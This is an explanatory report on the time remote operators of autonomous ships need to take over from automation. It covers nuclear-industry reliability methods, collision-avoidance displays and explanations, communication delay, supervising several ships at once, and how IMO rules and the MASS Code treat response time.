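A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA (2022), compares the full probability distributions of the time available and the time needed. To estimate available time, analysts can run a plant simulation several times under different conditions, do a simpler engineering calculation (such as how long a tank takes to reach a given level), or ask experts. They treat a low and a high estimate as percentiles and fit a probability curve through them.

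*Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) uses a simulation code to estimate how long operators have to prevent core damage. Running the simulation repeatedly takes a lot of work, so analysts often settle for a single best estimate. Suh (2021) considers this insufficient for severe accidents.

Analysts estimate required time from simulator records or interviews with operators, asking about the slowest and fastest crews as well as the average. They can also add up the time for detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and adjust for conditions such as fatigue or inexperience. In the guide's example, if half the crews start a portable generator within 30 minutes and 95 percent within 40 minutes, those two points determine the distribution of required time. If analysts have only one estimate, they can treat it as the median and use a log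 standard deviation of 0.28, which comes from control-room data. The guide warns that this may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant. The agency's software accepts a single fixed number for available time but not for required time.

A worked example in the guide shows how much these choices affect the result. The median required time is 20 minutes and the median available time is 30, with 95th percentiles of 24 and 35. If both times are lognormally distributed, the probability that the required time exceeds the available time is 0.0029. If the available time is fixed at 30 minutes, the probability falls to 0.00013, less than a twentieth as much. If the available time follows a Weibull distribution, which here has a longer tail of short times, the probability rises to 0.025. Two percentiles are not enough to tell which distribution is right, so a result like 0.0029 is accurate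 to within a factor of ten at best.

IDHEAS-ECA also treats the probability of being late, P_t, separately from the probability of a mistake in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, P_c. The overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t). In the eight-minute encounter, 2.5 percent of operators are late. If operators also have a 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake even with enough time, the overall probability of failure is 7.4 percent. More time reduces the chance of being late but may do little to prevent mistakes.

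#### How wide the spread really is

The default of 0.28 now looks too narrow for quick tasks. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reviews analyses of response times from experiments with nuclear operators. Lognormal curves generally fit better than the alternatives. But a preliminary analysis found much more spread in tasks that take less than about 20 minutes, and in some data the 95th percentile was six times the median. For longer tasks, a factor of two seems a reasonable bound. Ship takeovers are short tasks, so the wider spread may be nearer the mark for them. The effect on the example is large:

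| 95th percentile ÷ median | Log standard deviation | Late with 8 minutes | Late with 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (NRC's default) | 0.28 | 0.02% | 3% |
| 2 (Chang, long tasks) | 0.42 | 1% | 11% |
| 2.3 (the ship example) | 0.5 | 2.5% | 15% |
| 6 (Chang, widest short tasks) | 1.09 | 18% | 32% |

All four rows have a median of three minutes, so a regulator could not tell them apart if a company reported only its operators' median time.

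Some of the slowest crews in these data had first made a mistake, such as starting with the wrong procedure. The method is supposed to count such cases under P_c, so leaving them in P_t may count the same failure twice. A ship designer who wants to know how often operators fail for any reason could keep these cases in P_t without adding a separate probability for the same mistakes.

The evidence on available time is even weaker. Chang found little information about its uncertainty and suggests using fixed values until better guidance exists, although the 2022 guide warns that a fixed value underestimates the probability that operators will respond too late. Operators' actions also change the available time, as when they adjust the flow of water to a steam generator or slow a ship before deciding what else to do.

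Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, developed guidance on both distributions from research data, data analysis and expert knowledge. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes the expert part, which was small. Four specialists from the regulator and two from industry met online for two and a half hours, and two more people from industry answered by email. They discussed good practice and pitfalls but did not estimate any times.

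### Adapting the methods to autonomous ships

A remote operator switches between supervising a ship and controlling it, depending on what its software can handle at that moment, whereas a nuclear operator follows written procedures in a plant where the automation's tasks are fairly fixed. Cheng and colleagues argue that existing methods don't account for this switching, and that estimates for autonomous ships have had to rely mainly on expert judgement because accident data are scarce.

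They tried to do better in their ferry experiment, which began with a method called Human-System Interaction in Autonomy. Analysts first answer a fixed series of questions to draw a flowchart of how an encounter may unfold, given what the software can do. They then list the operator's and the software's tasks side by side and break them down until each consists of gathering information, deciding or acting. This shows where one depends on the other. For example, an operator who relies on an alert needs a different task list if the software does not detect its own failure. In earlier work, the researchers used this kind of analysis to list 190 possible human errors.

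The Bayesian network built from the experiment gives the probability of failure when operators have 20 or 60 seconds, but not the distribution of times that operators need. A designer whose ship allows 40 seconds would have to guess the probability of failure. Publishing every participant's takeover time, including the late ones, would be more useful to that designer than publishing the share who took over in time.

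The survey of captains by Wróbel and colleagues allows a rough check on the spread. If the answers for emergencies were lognormal, an average of 2.9 minutes and a longest answer of ten minutes among about 40 people would suggest a log standard deviation of 0.6 or 0.7, a little more than in the ship example. The real spread is probably wider, because each captain gave a typical time, which leaves out how much the same captain varies from one call to the next.

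A single curve may also be the wrong shape. IDHEAS-ECA lets analysts enter five percentiles instead of a curve when people fall into two distinct groups, as remote operators may well do. Suppose nine in ten alerts reach an operator at the desk, who needs a median of one minute, and the rest reach an operator elsewhere, who needs a median of six. With the same log standard deviation of 0.5 for both groups, about 6.5 percent of takeovers miss a five-minute limit. Nearly all of the late takeovers involve operators away from the desk, so requiring someone to be there at all times would nearly eliminate them.

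According to the nuclear guidance, a crew that is slow with one action has less time for the next. This also matters for centres that supervise several ships. If two ships raise an alert at the same time and each allows eight minutes, an operator who deals with them in turn has to make both decisions within eight minutes. With the figures from the ship example, the second takeover would be late about a quarter of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a single ship. Even that estimate assumes the operator can leave the first ship as soon as they have given it the right command.

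### Whether software can calculate its own deadline

An analyst can study available time for weeks before a ship sails, but software has to calculate the response deadline, T_DL, during the voyage. Rødseth and colleagues concede that other ships may turn unexpectedly while it is under way.

The available time can change suddenly when another ship turns. For example, an operator's ship and another ship approach each other at 15 knots each, with 6 miles between them and their courses 2 miles apart. The formula predicts that they will pass 2 miles clear, so there is no deadline and no alert. After six minutes, the other ship turns onto a collision course. The operator then has about five minutes before the ships are 1.5 miles apart, or about four if the alert comes a minute after the turn. If the median time operators need is three minutes, about 28 percent of them would be late.

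Software can allow for this by attaching a probability to its deadline. If the available time has a median of five minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.4, it exceeds 2.6 minutes in 95 percent of cases. The software could then use 2.6 minutes as the deadline and report a 5 percent chance that the available time is shorter. This is a weaker guarantee than a true minimum, but testers can check it against recorded encounters. Researchers have used ships' broadcast positions to find vessels that behave abnormally. Software could shorten its deadline near such a vessel, although many small boats do not broadcast their positions.

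Objects the software misses are harder to account for because it has no r or v for them to use in the formula. If it misses two ships in a hundred and the operator never notices them, the failure rate in the eight-minute encounter rises from 2.5 to 4.4 percent, and missed ships cause nearly as many failures as slow operators.

*Foundation models on the bridge* explains why designers can't simply list what the software will miss. Developers train object detectors on a fixed set of categories, and many rare hazards fall outside it. The situations a trained model can handle also depend on its training data in undocumented ways, so its operational design domain is hard to specify.

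Sudden failures shorten the deadline. If the steering fails when the two ships in the head-on encounter are two miles apart, they will be 1.5 miles apart a minute later. Vibration sensors can sometimes reveal a worn bearing in advance, but they won't predict a blown fuse, so a cautious system would calculate its deadline as if the worst single fault were about to happen. If the ship had only one steering system, that deadline would often be too short for anyone not already at the controls. A second, independent system could keep the ship manoeuvring and give the operator more time, so backup equipment affects how far from the controls an operator may be.

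### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

Some engineers try to detect when the software can't handle a situation, without predicting why. One kind of monitor looks for a component that is performing worse than usual, such as a camera system in bad weather. Another looks for scenes unlike those the vehicle has encountered before. Large AI models are good at interpreting strange scenes, but they are slow and take a lot of computing power to run continuously. Researchers have therefore proposed using a fast monitor that needs little computing power to check every scene and call the slower model only when something looks unusual.

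Semantic Lookout's anomaly test used the fast kind of monitor. The researchers knew of no other work on this problem with cameras aboard ships, so the test provides most of the available evidence from sea. The monitor caught all ten staged emergencies, but this proves little, because a monitor that missed a quarter of all emergencies would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 18.

The test's false-alarm rate of about 4 percent also matters more when emergencies are rare. If one image in 10,000 showed a real emergency, the operator would get about 400 false alarms for every real emergency. Combining several images before raising an alert would reduce that number, but each extra image uses up available time.

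The test showed whether an image looked unusual, but not how far away the danger was or how many seconds of warning the monitor gave. No monitor can respond to a hazard until the camera can see it. If the camera can make out a diver's flag at 200 metres, a boat moving at five knots will reach the flag in 78 seconds. Someone already at the controls might respond in time, but if people needed a median of three minutes, nearly everyone would be too late.

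An unusual scene isn't necessarily dangerous. A harbour full of flags for a festival might trigger the monitor even though collision avoidance still works, so this kind of warning can't serve as a deadline.

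## What information an operator needs to judge whether to overrule

An operator can go wrong by leaving a failing system alone or by overruling one that was right, and the second mistake can be as dangerous as the first. If Marit has begun a correct turn to pass behind a yacht, an operator who reverses the turn may put the two vessels back on a collision course. The operator therefore needs enough information to tell a good plan from a bad one, and needs to absorb it before time runs out.

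### Seven navigators and eight encounters

Norwegian researchers tested this judgement in 56 simulator trials, in which seven navigators each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight encounters. The traffic came from records of real ferry crossings in Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord. The navigators appear to be the group that Madsen et al. describe as senior deck-officer students with at least two years at sea.

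Each navigator stayed off the bridge until the system announced a possible conflict. They then had one to two minutes to look at the traffic and at a chart showing the original route and the proposed manoeuvre. If they did nothing, the ship carried out its plan. The researchers had written the plans by hand, and some were dangerous or poor. Experts had judged beforehand which ones called for an intervention, which gave two scores:

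sensitivity = necessary interventions made in time ÷ all cases that needed one

specificity = sound plans left alone ÷ all sound plans

Sensitivity and specificity both matter, because someone who always intervenes has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. The published totals imply that four of the eight encounters needed an intervention. One navigator intervened in seven of the eight, catching all four bad plans but also overruling three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two bad plans.

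The navigators supervised well in simple encounters, where they could infer from the plan how the system had interpreted the situation. If the plan turns the ship to starboard for a single crossing vessel, the system has evidently detected that vessel and is giving way. In complex traffic, the navigators found the plans harder to interpret and tended to take over. They did worst when a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the rules required the ferry to hold its course. Five of the seven navigators overruled a sound plan in that encounter. Two of them brought the ships dangerously close together without noticing, and in interviews afterwards they still believed they had understood the situation.

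How highly the navigators rated their understanding of the system's reasoning had no clear connection with how accurately they judged it. A company therefore can't learn by asking its operators whether they are ready to supervise.

Some of the unnecessary interventions were less serious than their scores suggest. Several navigators took over only to start the manoeuvre sooner, and the fastest took over after 15 seconds. A button to approve the plan and start it at once would have let them do this without a takeover.

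Half the encounters needed an intervention, but a real system should be wrong far less often. Suppose it proposes a bad plan in one encounter in 100, and the operator correctly judges three-quarters of both the good and the bad plans. In 400 encounters, the operator would stop three of the four bad plans and overrule 99 of the 396 good ones. Stopping the three bad plans would prevent at most three accidents, so supervision would cause more accidents than it prevented if more than three of the 99 mistaken interventions led to one. Operators who expect the system to be right would probably intervene less often, but they might then miss more of the bad plans.

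### What has to reach the operator

The navigators in Storfjorden saw the plan but not the reasons for it. They were also on a simulated bridge, with a better view than most control rooms offer. An operator ashore needs at least six things on the screen:

| Information | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| The reason for the alert | To look at the right ship and the right problem first |
| The time remaining | To know whether they can check the plan or have to act now |
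| The machine's present plan | To know what will happen if they do nothing |
| Nearby traffic, and which vessels the software has detected | To spot a plan that ignores a vessel |
| The vessel's own condition | To rule out manoeuvres it can't make, for example with a failed thruster |
| Who has control | To avoid steering against the software, or waiting for it while it waits for them |

Porathe's alarm display, with its countdown to the recommended manoeuvre, shows most of this information. An orange border marks the alarm as a warning, meaning that the ship can manage without manual action. One icon shows the other vessel as it would look from the bridge, and another shows the weather, because different collision rules apply in poor visibility. A line of text gives the software's analysis, for instance that a vessel on the port bow must give way and that the ship will hold its course.

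The operator could also correct the software's assumptions without taking over. If another ship announces by radio that it will turn, the operator clicks on that ship's intended route, and the software replans using it. This suits an operator who has one piece of information that the software lacks and no other reason to distrust it.

The Viking Sky blackout shows why an alert should also state what the machine will do next. In a storm and close to land, the automation shut down the ship's generators to protect them from damage. The crew restored power after about half an hour, when the ship was one ship's length from grounding. Porathe presumes that the engineers didn't realise the low-oil alarms would lead to a shutdown, though his account of the cause is provisional because he wrote it before investigators published their final report. He would have given the engineers a button to defer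 the shutdown, with oil pressure and cylinder temperature still on the screen, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. Shutting down an engine to protect it can endanger the ship, and the crew were better placed than the engine's software to weigh those risks.

Porathe's main rule for handover is that the automation must never stop controlling the ship and leave it to an unprepared operator. Taking control should also require a clear action. In his design, the operator presses a button on top of a joystick to suspend automatic operation, then turns the stick to set a heading or tilts it to move the ship forward, astern or sideways. The crew of HMNZS Manawanui, who didn't realise that their autopilot was still on, might have benefited from such a control.

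Porathe acknowledges that the display selects information based on the software's assessment of the situation, so if that assessment is wrong, the operator gets a clear summary of the wrong problem. The operator therefore also needs the radar picture and the camera images, and enough time to compare them with the summary.

### The MUNIN trials

Researchers had encountered several of these problems a decade earlier. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes two days of trials in the MUNIN project's prototype shore centre. Four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked through five scenarios: two engine faults, a ship that failed to give way, heavy weather, and a precise manoeuvre to meet a boarding crew. The operator's desk had a dashboard for each of six ships, each with nine panels flagged green, yellow or red.

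The flags gave a quick overview, but participants could overlook them. One operator missed an alarm while handling several tasks, and a participant thought they would probably miss any alarm that made no sound. Other alarms came too late because the designers had set the thresholds badly. Participants also had little sense of how fast a situation was getting worse, since a red flag looks the same whether the ship has two minutes or twenty. Man and colleagues concluded that a shore centre needs earlier alarms than a bridge, and that the alarms should show a trend. An engine temperature of 80 degrees means little by itself, but if it has risen ten degrees in five minutes, the operator can estimate how long they have.

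The chain of command also added delay. An operator who needed help had to ask a supervisor, who called a captain, and the captain made the final decision without having followed the ship. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage alone and later admitted that he had called the captain late. The captain then had to catch up through conversation and shared screens. A centre organised this way has to include the captain's time as well as the operator's when it sets T_MR.

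These were early trials with five people, about two hours of preparation and unfinished software, and Man and colleagues did not report response times. Newer displays have probably solved some of the problems with the flags, but they help less with the late call to the captain, because no rule told the operator when to ask for help.

### Whether explanations save time

Reading an explanation may take the operator less time than working out the software's reasons unaided. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes collision-avoidance software meant to keep explanations short by comparing the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. The software gives each possible manoeuvre penalties for collision risk, breaking the collision rules, leaving the planned course and speed, and changing course or speed again. It picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The display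 names the one penalty that the chosen manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative.

Suppose the software gives a turn to starboard a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the route, and gives keeping course 9 and 0. It chooses the turn because the total is lower, 5 against 9. The turn's biggest advantage is in collision risk, so the display shows how much further from the other ship it would take the operator's ship. The display leaves out the penalty for leaving the route, which makes the explanation quick to read but means the operator sees only an argument for the plan. If the software has missed a vessel, that vessel affects neither the penalties nor the explanation.

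Four experienced officers each watched four recorded encounters and accepted 12 of the 16 plans. They found the comparisons useful for understanding the software, but their answers also suggested extra workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the chart was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The study did not measure this, and the officers could pause and rewind the video.

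Three of the four officers rejected the software's plan for an encounter with two oncoming ships. They wanted to talk to the other crews and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the collision rules. For that decision they needed to know what those crews intended, which no explanation of the software's calculation could provide.

In a simulation of base defence with several uncrewed vehicles, participants performed better and trusted the software more appropriately when they could see its reasoning and uncertainty. They did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. If the same happens at sea, explanations may improve decisions when operators have minutes to respond, but make them act too late when they have only seconds.

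In an experiment described in *When more is less*, 48 people used a self-driving car that could ask them to take over. They took over more slowly when the car's assistant was more reliable, which is another reason better software may lengthen T_MR.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to the risk and the operator's workload. Jose and colleagues suggest giving explanations on request. Both ideas are sensible, but requesting an explanation takes time, and an operator who wrongly believes they understand the situation won't request one. The operator should at least see the plan and the time remaining without asking.

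### Plans that operators accept without checking

An operator can also decide quickly by not checking at all, so a short response time is a good sign only if the decisions are also right. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, gave nautical students and licensed navigators displays that showed different aspects of the software's reasoning. Participants preferred the displays that helped them project what would happen next. But the displays did not improve all three levels of situation awareness equally, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. In another experiment, information that made a situation more ambiguous seemed to encourage complacency, and people decided faster but performed worse.

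In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed 66 people, about half of them captains or officers of the watch, two ship encounters along with advice from a simulated assistant. One respondent hoped to use the time saved to analyze more deeply what the assistant couldn't know about. Others expected that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that juniors would never learn to judge traffic.

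The respondents mostly denied that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, with a median answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is weak evidence that operators would resist bad advice, because the assistant was always right and respondents had assessed each situation on their own before seeing its recommendation. In a control room, the recommendation usually arrives with the alert.

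A display could follow the survey's order by showing the traffic for a few seconds before the plan, so that the operator forms a view first. This would add time to every encounter, so it makes sense only when the deadline allows it. Marking the vessels that the software has taken into account would take less time, because the operator could compare the marks with the radar picture at a glance. Companies could also include bad plans in simulator sessions and record how many their operators catch. Such tests matter more with Porathe's countdown, because an operator who has checked the plan and one who is looking at another screen produce the same result.

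### Link delay and poor pictures

Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel (2025), in *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, measured the link to a test boat in a harbour over two mobile networks:

| | Telekom 5G | Vodafone LTE |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay for commands | 277–283 milliseconds | 625 milliseconds |
| Average delay for video | 63–86 milliseconds | 85–131 milliseconds |
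| Video data lost | 3–5% | 15–24% |
| With two control stations connected | Link held | Link lost |

The signal weakened near cranes and dry docks. The comparison involves two companies as well as two technologies, so it doesn't show that LTE is always this poor. Even the slower link stayed within the limits of one second for commands and 2.5 seconds for video, which the researchers took from industry guidance.

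Those limits look generous beside experiments with land vehicles. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, had 20 people steer a simulated car through two lane changes:

| Delay (milliseconds) | Steering error compared with no delay | Time taken (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
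| 500 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 900 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Lim and colleagues put the limit on delay at about 300 milliseconds, because participants hit more obstacles above that. Steering error became significantly worse than with no delay only at 500 milliseconds. With the longest delay, participants drove faster and seemed to put arriving ahead of safety. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a small robot slowed down instead, and the change first became significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Slowing down is the safer response, but it leaves less time if the vehicle has to get out of the way.

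Delays in the video and in the commands add up. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), software steered a simulated car using delayed video. Delaying the commands as well, by about a tenth of a second, made the car less stable.

The right display can compensate for some of this. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) compared operators controlling an underwater vehicle with a first-person view, vibrating feedback or a view from outside the vehicle. The choice made no measurable difference with delays of up to 0.2 seconds. At half a second, operators with the first-person view took longer than those with vibration. At a full second, those with the outside view finished fastest, probably because they could still see where the vehicle was relative to its surroundings.

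Ships can usually tolerate much longer delays. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* estimated how much delay would cause a 172-metre cargo ship to collide, and the averages ranged from 0.2 to 8.53 minutes. Even the shortest, 12 seconds, is far longer than an ordinary link delay, though a lost connection could easily last that long. In *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication* (2017), a remote control system designed to allow for delay changed a real ship's course by 20 degrees within a minute and overshot by less than 5 percent.

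Picture quality probably matters more than link delay when an operator is judging a plan. Boonsuk (2023) concluded in *Spatial Cognition of Interactive Teleoperation through Virtual Reality Technology* that image quality is more critical than image delay, but the published summary gives no figures. In a simulator test described in the review of decision support, an operator used radar alone and then radar with a narrow camera view. With the camera, the operator chose a safer manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

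Lost data can freeze or blur the image just when the operator wants to check whether the software has missed something. When bandwidth is limited, the ship should send the most useful information first. Bokern and colleagues note that industry guidelines call for this, although their test system did not yet do it. Radar contacts and the ship's position need much less data than video from four cameras, so they could still get through on a poor link.

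### Several ships and two alerts at once

In one concept for the open sea, an operator looks at each of six ships for ten minutes an hour, leaving each unwatched for the other 50. If a fault begins at a random moment and raises no alert, the operator will see it after 21 minutes on average and 50 at worst, provided they recognise it as soon as they look. This delay may be acceptable for a slow leak but not for a drifting position sensor near a reef. The review of decision support adds that, with current displays, it is hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship properly.

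Murai (2026), in *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, reports a more encouraging result from Japan. An experienced captain watched charts, camera images and sound from four vessels while sensors tracked the captain's gaze and heartbeat. The captain's gaze changed with how crowded the water was, but mental workload stayed stable. However, the captain was watching a replay, so never had to take over a ship. Murai concludes that operators need experience of the particular ships and waters. They also have to combine information that isn't equally recent, since the radar picture from one ship may be older than the video from another.

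Monitoring four ships that need no help is easier than helping one while watching the other three. In the Trondheim ferry experiment, supervising three vessels made some people respond late, although only one vessel was in danger. Researchers have hardly tested what happens when two ships need help at once. The missed alarm in the MUNIN trials is some of the closest evidence.

Simple arithmetic shows how often it could happen. Suppose each of six ships raises an alert every eight hours on average, at random, and each alert takes ten minutes to deal with. While the operator is busy with one ship, the chance that at least one of the other five raises an alert is

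1 − e^(−5 × 10 ÷ 480) ≈ 10 percent

Six ships would raise 18 alerts a day, so alerts would overlap nearly twice a day. With three ships, they would overlap about once every three days. Halving the number of ships therefore removes about four-fifths of the overlaps. Real alerts would overlap more often, because fog, dense traffic or a network failure can affect several ships at once.

When two alerts overlap, the operator should usually start with the ship that has less time left, even if its alert came second. Suppose ship A raises an alert with eight minutes left, and a minute later ship B raises one with three minutes left. Each takes three minutes to resolve. An operator who finishes A first will resolve B two minutes late. One who switches to B at once will resolve it just in time, and can then start A again and finish with a minute to spare. Few people could work this out under pressure,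 so the display should rank alerts by time remaining. It should also remind the operator what they had already done on ship A.

If the deadlines are too close together for one person, a second operator has to take over one of the ships. That operator starts out knowing nothing about the situation, so a centre should transfer the ship as soon as the alerts overlap instead of waiting until the first operator falls behind. One spare operator could cover several desks on an ordinary day. In a storm or a network failure, when many ships need an operator at once, some would have to wait in a fallback state.

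## How maritime rules treat the time to decide

Most maritime rules assume that a qualified person is awake on the bridge and already knows what is happening, so they seldom state how long that person may take to decide. The few that set times in seconds or minutes deal with people who have fallen asleep or are somewhere else. IMO's code for autonomous ships has to cover both situations but gives no time for either.

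### Rules for an officer on the bridge

Rule 8 of the collision regulations requires ships to take avoiding action "in ample time", if the circumstances allow. The officer on watch has to judge how much time is ample, which depends on the ships, the traffic and the weather. If the crew need more time to assess the situation, the same rule requires them to slow down, stop or reverse. Slowing the ship is therefore often a sound first response, both legally and practically, for a remote operator who has just received an alert.

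The yacht has to give way, and Rule 17 requires Marit to keep its course and speed at first. Marit may act once it becomes apparent that the yacht isn't giving way, and must act once the yacht can no longer prevent a collision alone. An officer who has followed the yacht for ten minutes has a good chance of recognising both moments. An operator who gets an alert between them doesn't know how long the yacht has been failing to give way unless the display shows it. Software needs a threshold for each moment, but the rule gives none, so designers have to choose them.

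The SOLAS convention is stricter about steering. Under regulation V/24, a crew using an autopilot in dense traffic, poor visibility or another hazardous situation must be able to take manual control immediately. The officer on watch must also have a qualified helmsperson available without delay. The crew must test the manual steering after long use of the autopilot and before entering waters that need special caution.

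The regulation can require such a quick response because two people share the work. The officer has been following the traffic, and the helmsperson only has to steer. A remote operator may have to do both jobs moments after looking at a different ship.

Under STCW, the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, officers taking over a watch must first satisfy themselves about the ship's position, course, speed and surroundings. If the officer on watch is avoiding a hazard, the handover must wait until the manoeuvre is over. When an autonomous system requests a takeover, the operator usually has to take control during the hazard, because the hazard is the reason for the request.

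### Alarms for people who are asleep or elsewhere

Most merchant ships have an alarm that checks whether the officer on watch is still responding. If the system detects no activity for a set period of between 3 and 12 minutes, it escalates in stages. IMO's performance standard gives these times since the last sign of activity:

| Stage | Shortest setting (minutes:seconds) | Longest setting (minutes:seconds) |
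|---|---|---|
| Light on the bridge | 3:00 | 12:00 |
| Sound on the bridge | 3:15 | 12:15 |
| Alarm for the master or backup officer | 3:30 | 12:30 |
| Alarm for other crew | 5:00 | 14:00 |

On larger ships, the last stage may come up to 90 seconds later, to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge.

At its longest setting, the bridge watch alarm doesn't sound outside the bridge for twelve and a half minutes. Captains in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, so a ship could go about 15 minutes with nobody in control, covering nearly four miles at 15 knots. If an officer fell asleep when another ship was six miles away and closing at 30 knots, the ships would collide at about the time the alarm's warning light came on.

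The alarm can stop a ship from sailing for hours with a sleeping officer, but it is too slow to prevent a collision that is minutes away. It also shows only that somebody is awake. A control centre could use the same idea with shorter delays, and might ask the operator a question about the traffic on the screen instead of asking for a button press.

Engine rooms offer a closer precedent for an operator who is away from the controls. SOLAS lets engineers leave the engine room unattended if the arrangements keep the ship as safe as one with engineers on watch. Alarms must sound in the engineers' public rooms and in at least one engineer's cabin. If nobody attends to an alarm within a limited time, the system sends a general call to the engineers. IMO's Code on Alerts and Indicators caps that time at five minutes.

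If a serious fault creates an immediate danger, a safety system must automatically shut down the affected part of the plant. It may stop the ship's propulsion only for faults that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. On ships built since July 2004, the officer on watch must get a warning early enough to assess the ship's situation before the automation slows or stops the propulsion. The officer must also have a chance to intervene, unless intervening would quickly destroy the engine.

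An engineer can take several minutes to arrive because a stopped engine is usually safe from further damage. The ship may not be safe, as the blackout on Viking Sky showed, so these rules also involve the officer on the bridge. On a ship with an empty bridge, a remote operator would need the same warning and enough time to act on it.

### What the MASS Code asks for

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July. Autonomous ships must still follow the collision regulations, including Rule 8, and have no privileges over other ships.

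IMO uses the words "ample time" again in paragraph 8.7.4, where they refer to giving a crew member or remote operator enough time and information to establish situation awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. In Rule 8, they refer to acting well before a collision. A ship can meet one requirement and fail the other, for example when an operator gets ample time with five minutes' notice but doesn't turn until the last moment.

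Several other provisions also concern time:

| Paragraph | Situation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7.4 | A crew member or remote operator prepares to take control | "Ample time" |
| 10.7 | Someone takes over from the software or corrects it | A time frame that minimises risk and disruption |
| 14.2 | A master assumes command in a control centre, or a remote operator takes over a watch | "Sufficient time" |
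| 16.5 | Someone overrides the navigation system | "Immediately" |
| 8.4 | The ship is in a fallback state | Until it is back within its operational envelope |

Neither these provisions nor the annexes give a figure in seconds or minutes for the operator's response time. The few numbers in the code concern other things, such as keeping a ship's operating data for at least 30 days. An annex on describing a ship's limits suggests a maximum of "X" ships within six nautical miles, with X for the designer to fill in. The model record for a control centre has a space for link delay but none specifically for the operator's response time, though a flag state could enter that time among the centre's human limitations.

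Paragraph 8.7.2 sounds stricter than 8.7.4. Under it, the people responsible for managing the ship should always be able and prepared to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". A more workable reading is that operators must be trained, fit for duty and within reach of the controls, and that designers must give them enough time to get ready. The paragraph could also mean that someone must be at the controls at all times, as in the view that a person must be able to take control at once. But paragraph 8.7.4 would then have little purpose, since someone who is already following the ship needs little time to understand the situation. "Without risk" can't be literal, because every takeover carries some risk.

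Under paragraph 10.7, the software should allow a timely takeover, give operators accurate information and let them check what the system is doing at any moment. The phrase about minimising risk is useful because the fastest takeover isn't always the safest. For example, the second mate of the cruise ship made its swings worse when he switched to manual steering without knowing what was causing them. The phrase also allows a gradual transfer like the one in Semantic Lookout, although the word "immediately" in paragraph 16.5 may not.

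The override in paragraph 16.5 should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and usable from any place where someone can control navigation. Under other provisions, only one place should have control at a time, and people both aboard and ashore should be able to see which one. The loss of HMNZS Manawanui suggests that showing where control lies may matter as much as providing an override switch.

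Paragraph 14.2 covers planned handovers, which can usually wait until people are ready. A new master or watchkeeper should have time to establish situation awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the control centre. That standard is hard to meet in an emergency. If an operator with two alerts passes one ship to a colleague when three minutes are left, the colleague can't learn the ship in that time. A centre would have to familiarise its spare operators in advance with every ship they might receive.

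The code's provisions on ample and sufficient time are in a part that applies in all cases. Its override provision is in a part whose chapters a flag state may waive, depending on the ship's functions. If a ship's navigators stayed aboard and only its chief engineer moved ashore, as in the trial with Marit, the provision on overriding autonomous or remote navigation would be irrelevant, but the engineer would still need ample time to respond to a machinery fault.

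The wording changed in small ways shortly before adoption. In February 2026, *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, reviewed the draft for consistency. IACS is an association of classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and check compliance. The draft then defined a "control action" as gathering information, analysing it or carrying out a physical action. The adopted definition adds decision-making, so the time a person spends deciding is now explicitly part of control.

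The sponsors also found that the draft used the terms "remote operator", "ROC operator", "operator" and "human operator", and they couldn't agree on how to resolve this. The adopted code still uses several of these terms. The choice of term matters in a centre where an operator notices the problem but a master decides what to do, as the captain did in the MUNIN trials. The time would then have to be ample for both.

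### A switch, time to understand and a fallback

These provisions are compatible if each covers a different part of the takeover. The override has to work as soon as somebody uses it, the operator needs enough time to understand the situation, and the ship has to stay safe if that time runs out.

Suppose Marit's software raises an alert four minutes before the last useful moment to turn, and the operator needs 90 seconds to understand the situation and choose a response. An operator who sees an obvious mistake can override the software after five seconds. Otherwise, the software keeps steering while the operator studies the traffic, which leaves two and a half minutes to spare. If nobody has answered after two minutes, the ship starts to slow while it still has room to stop.

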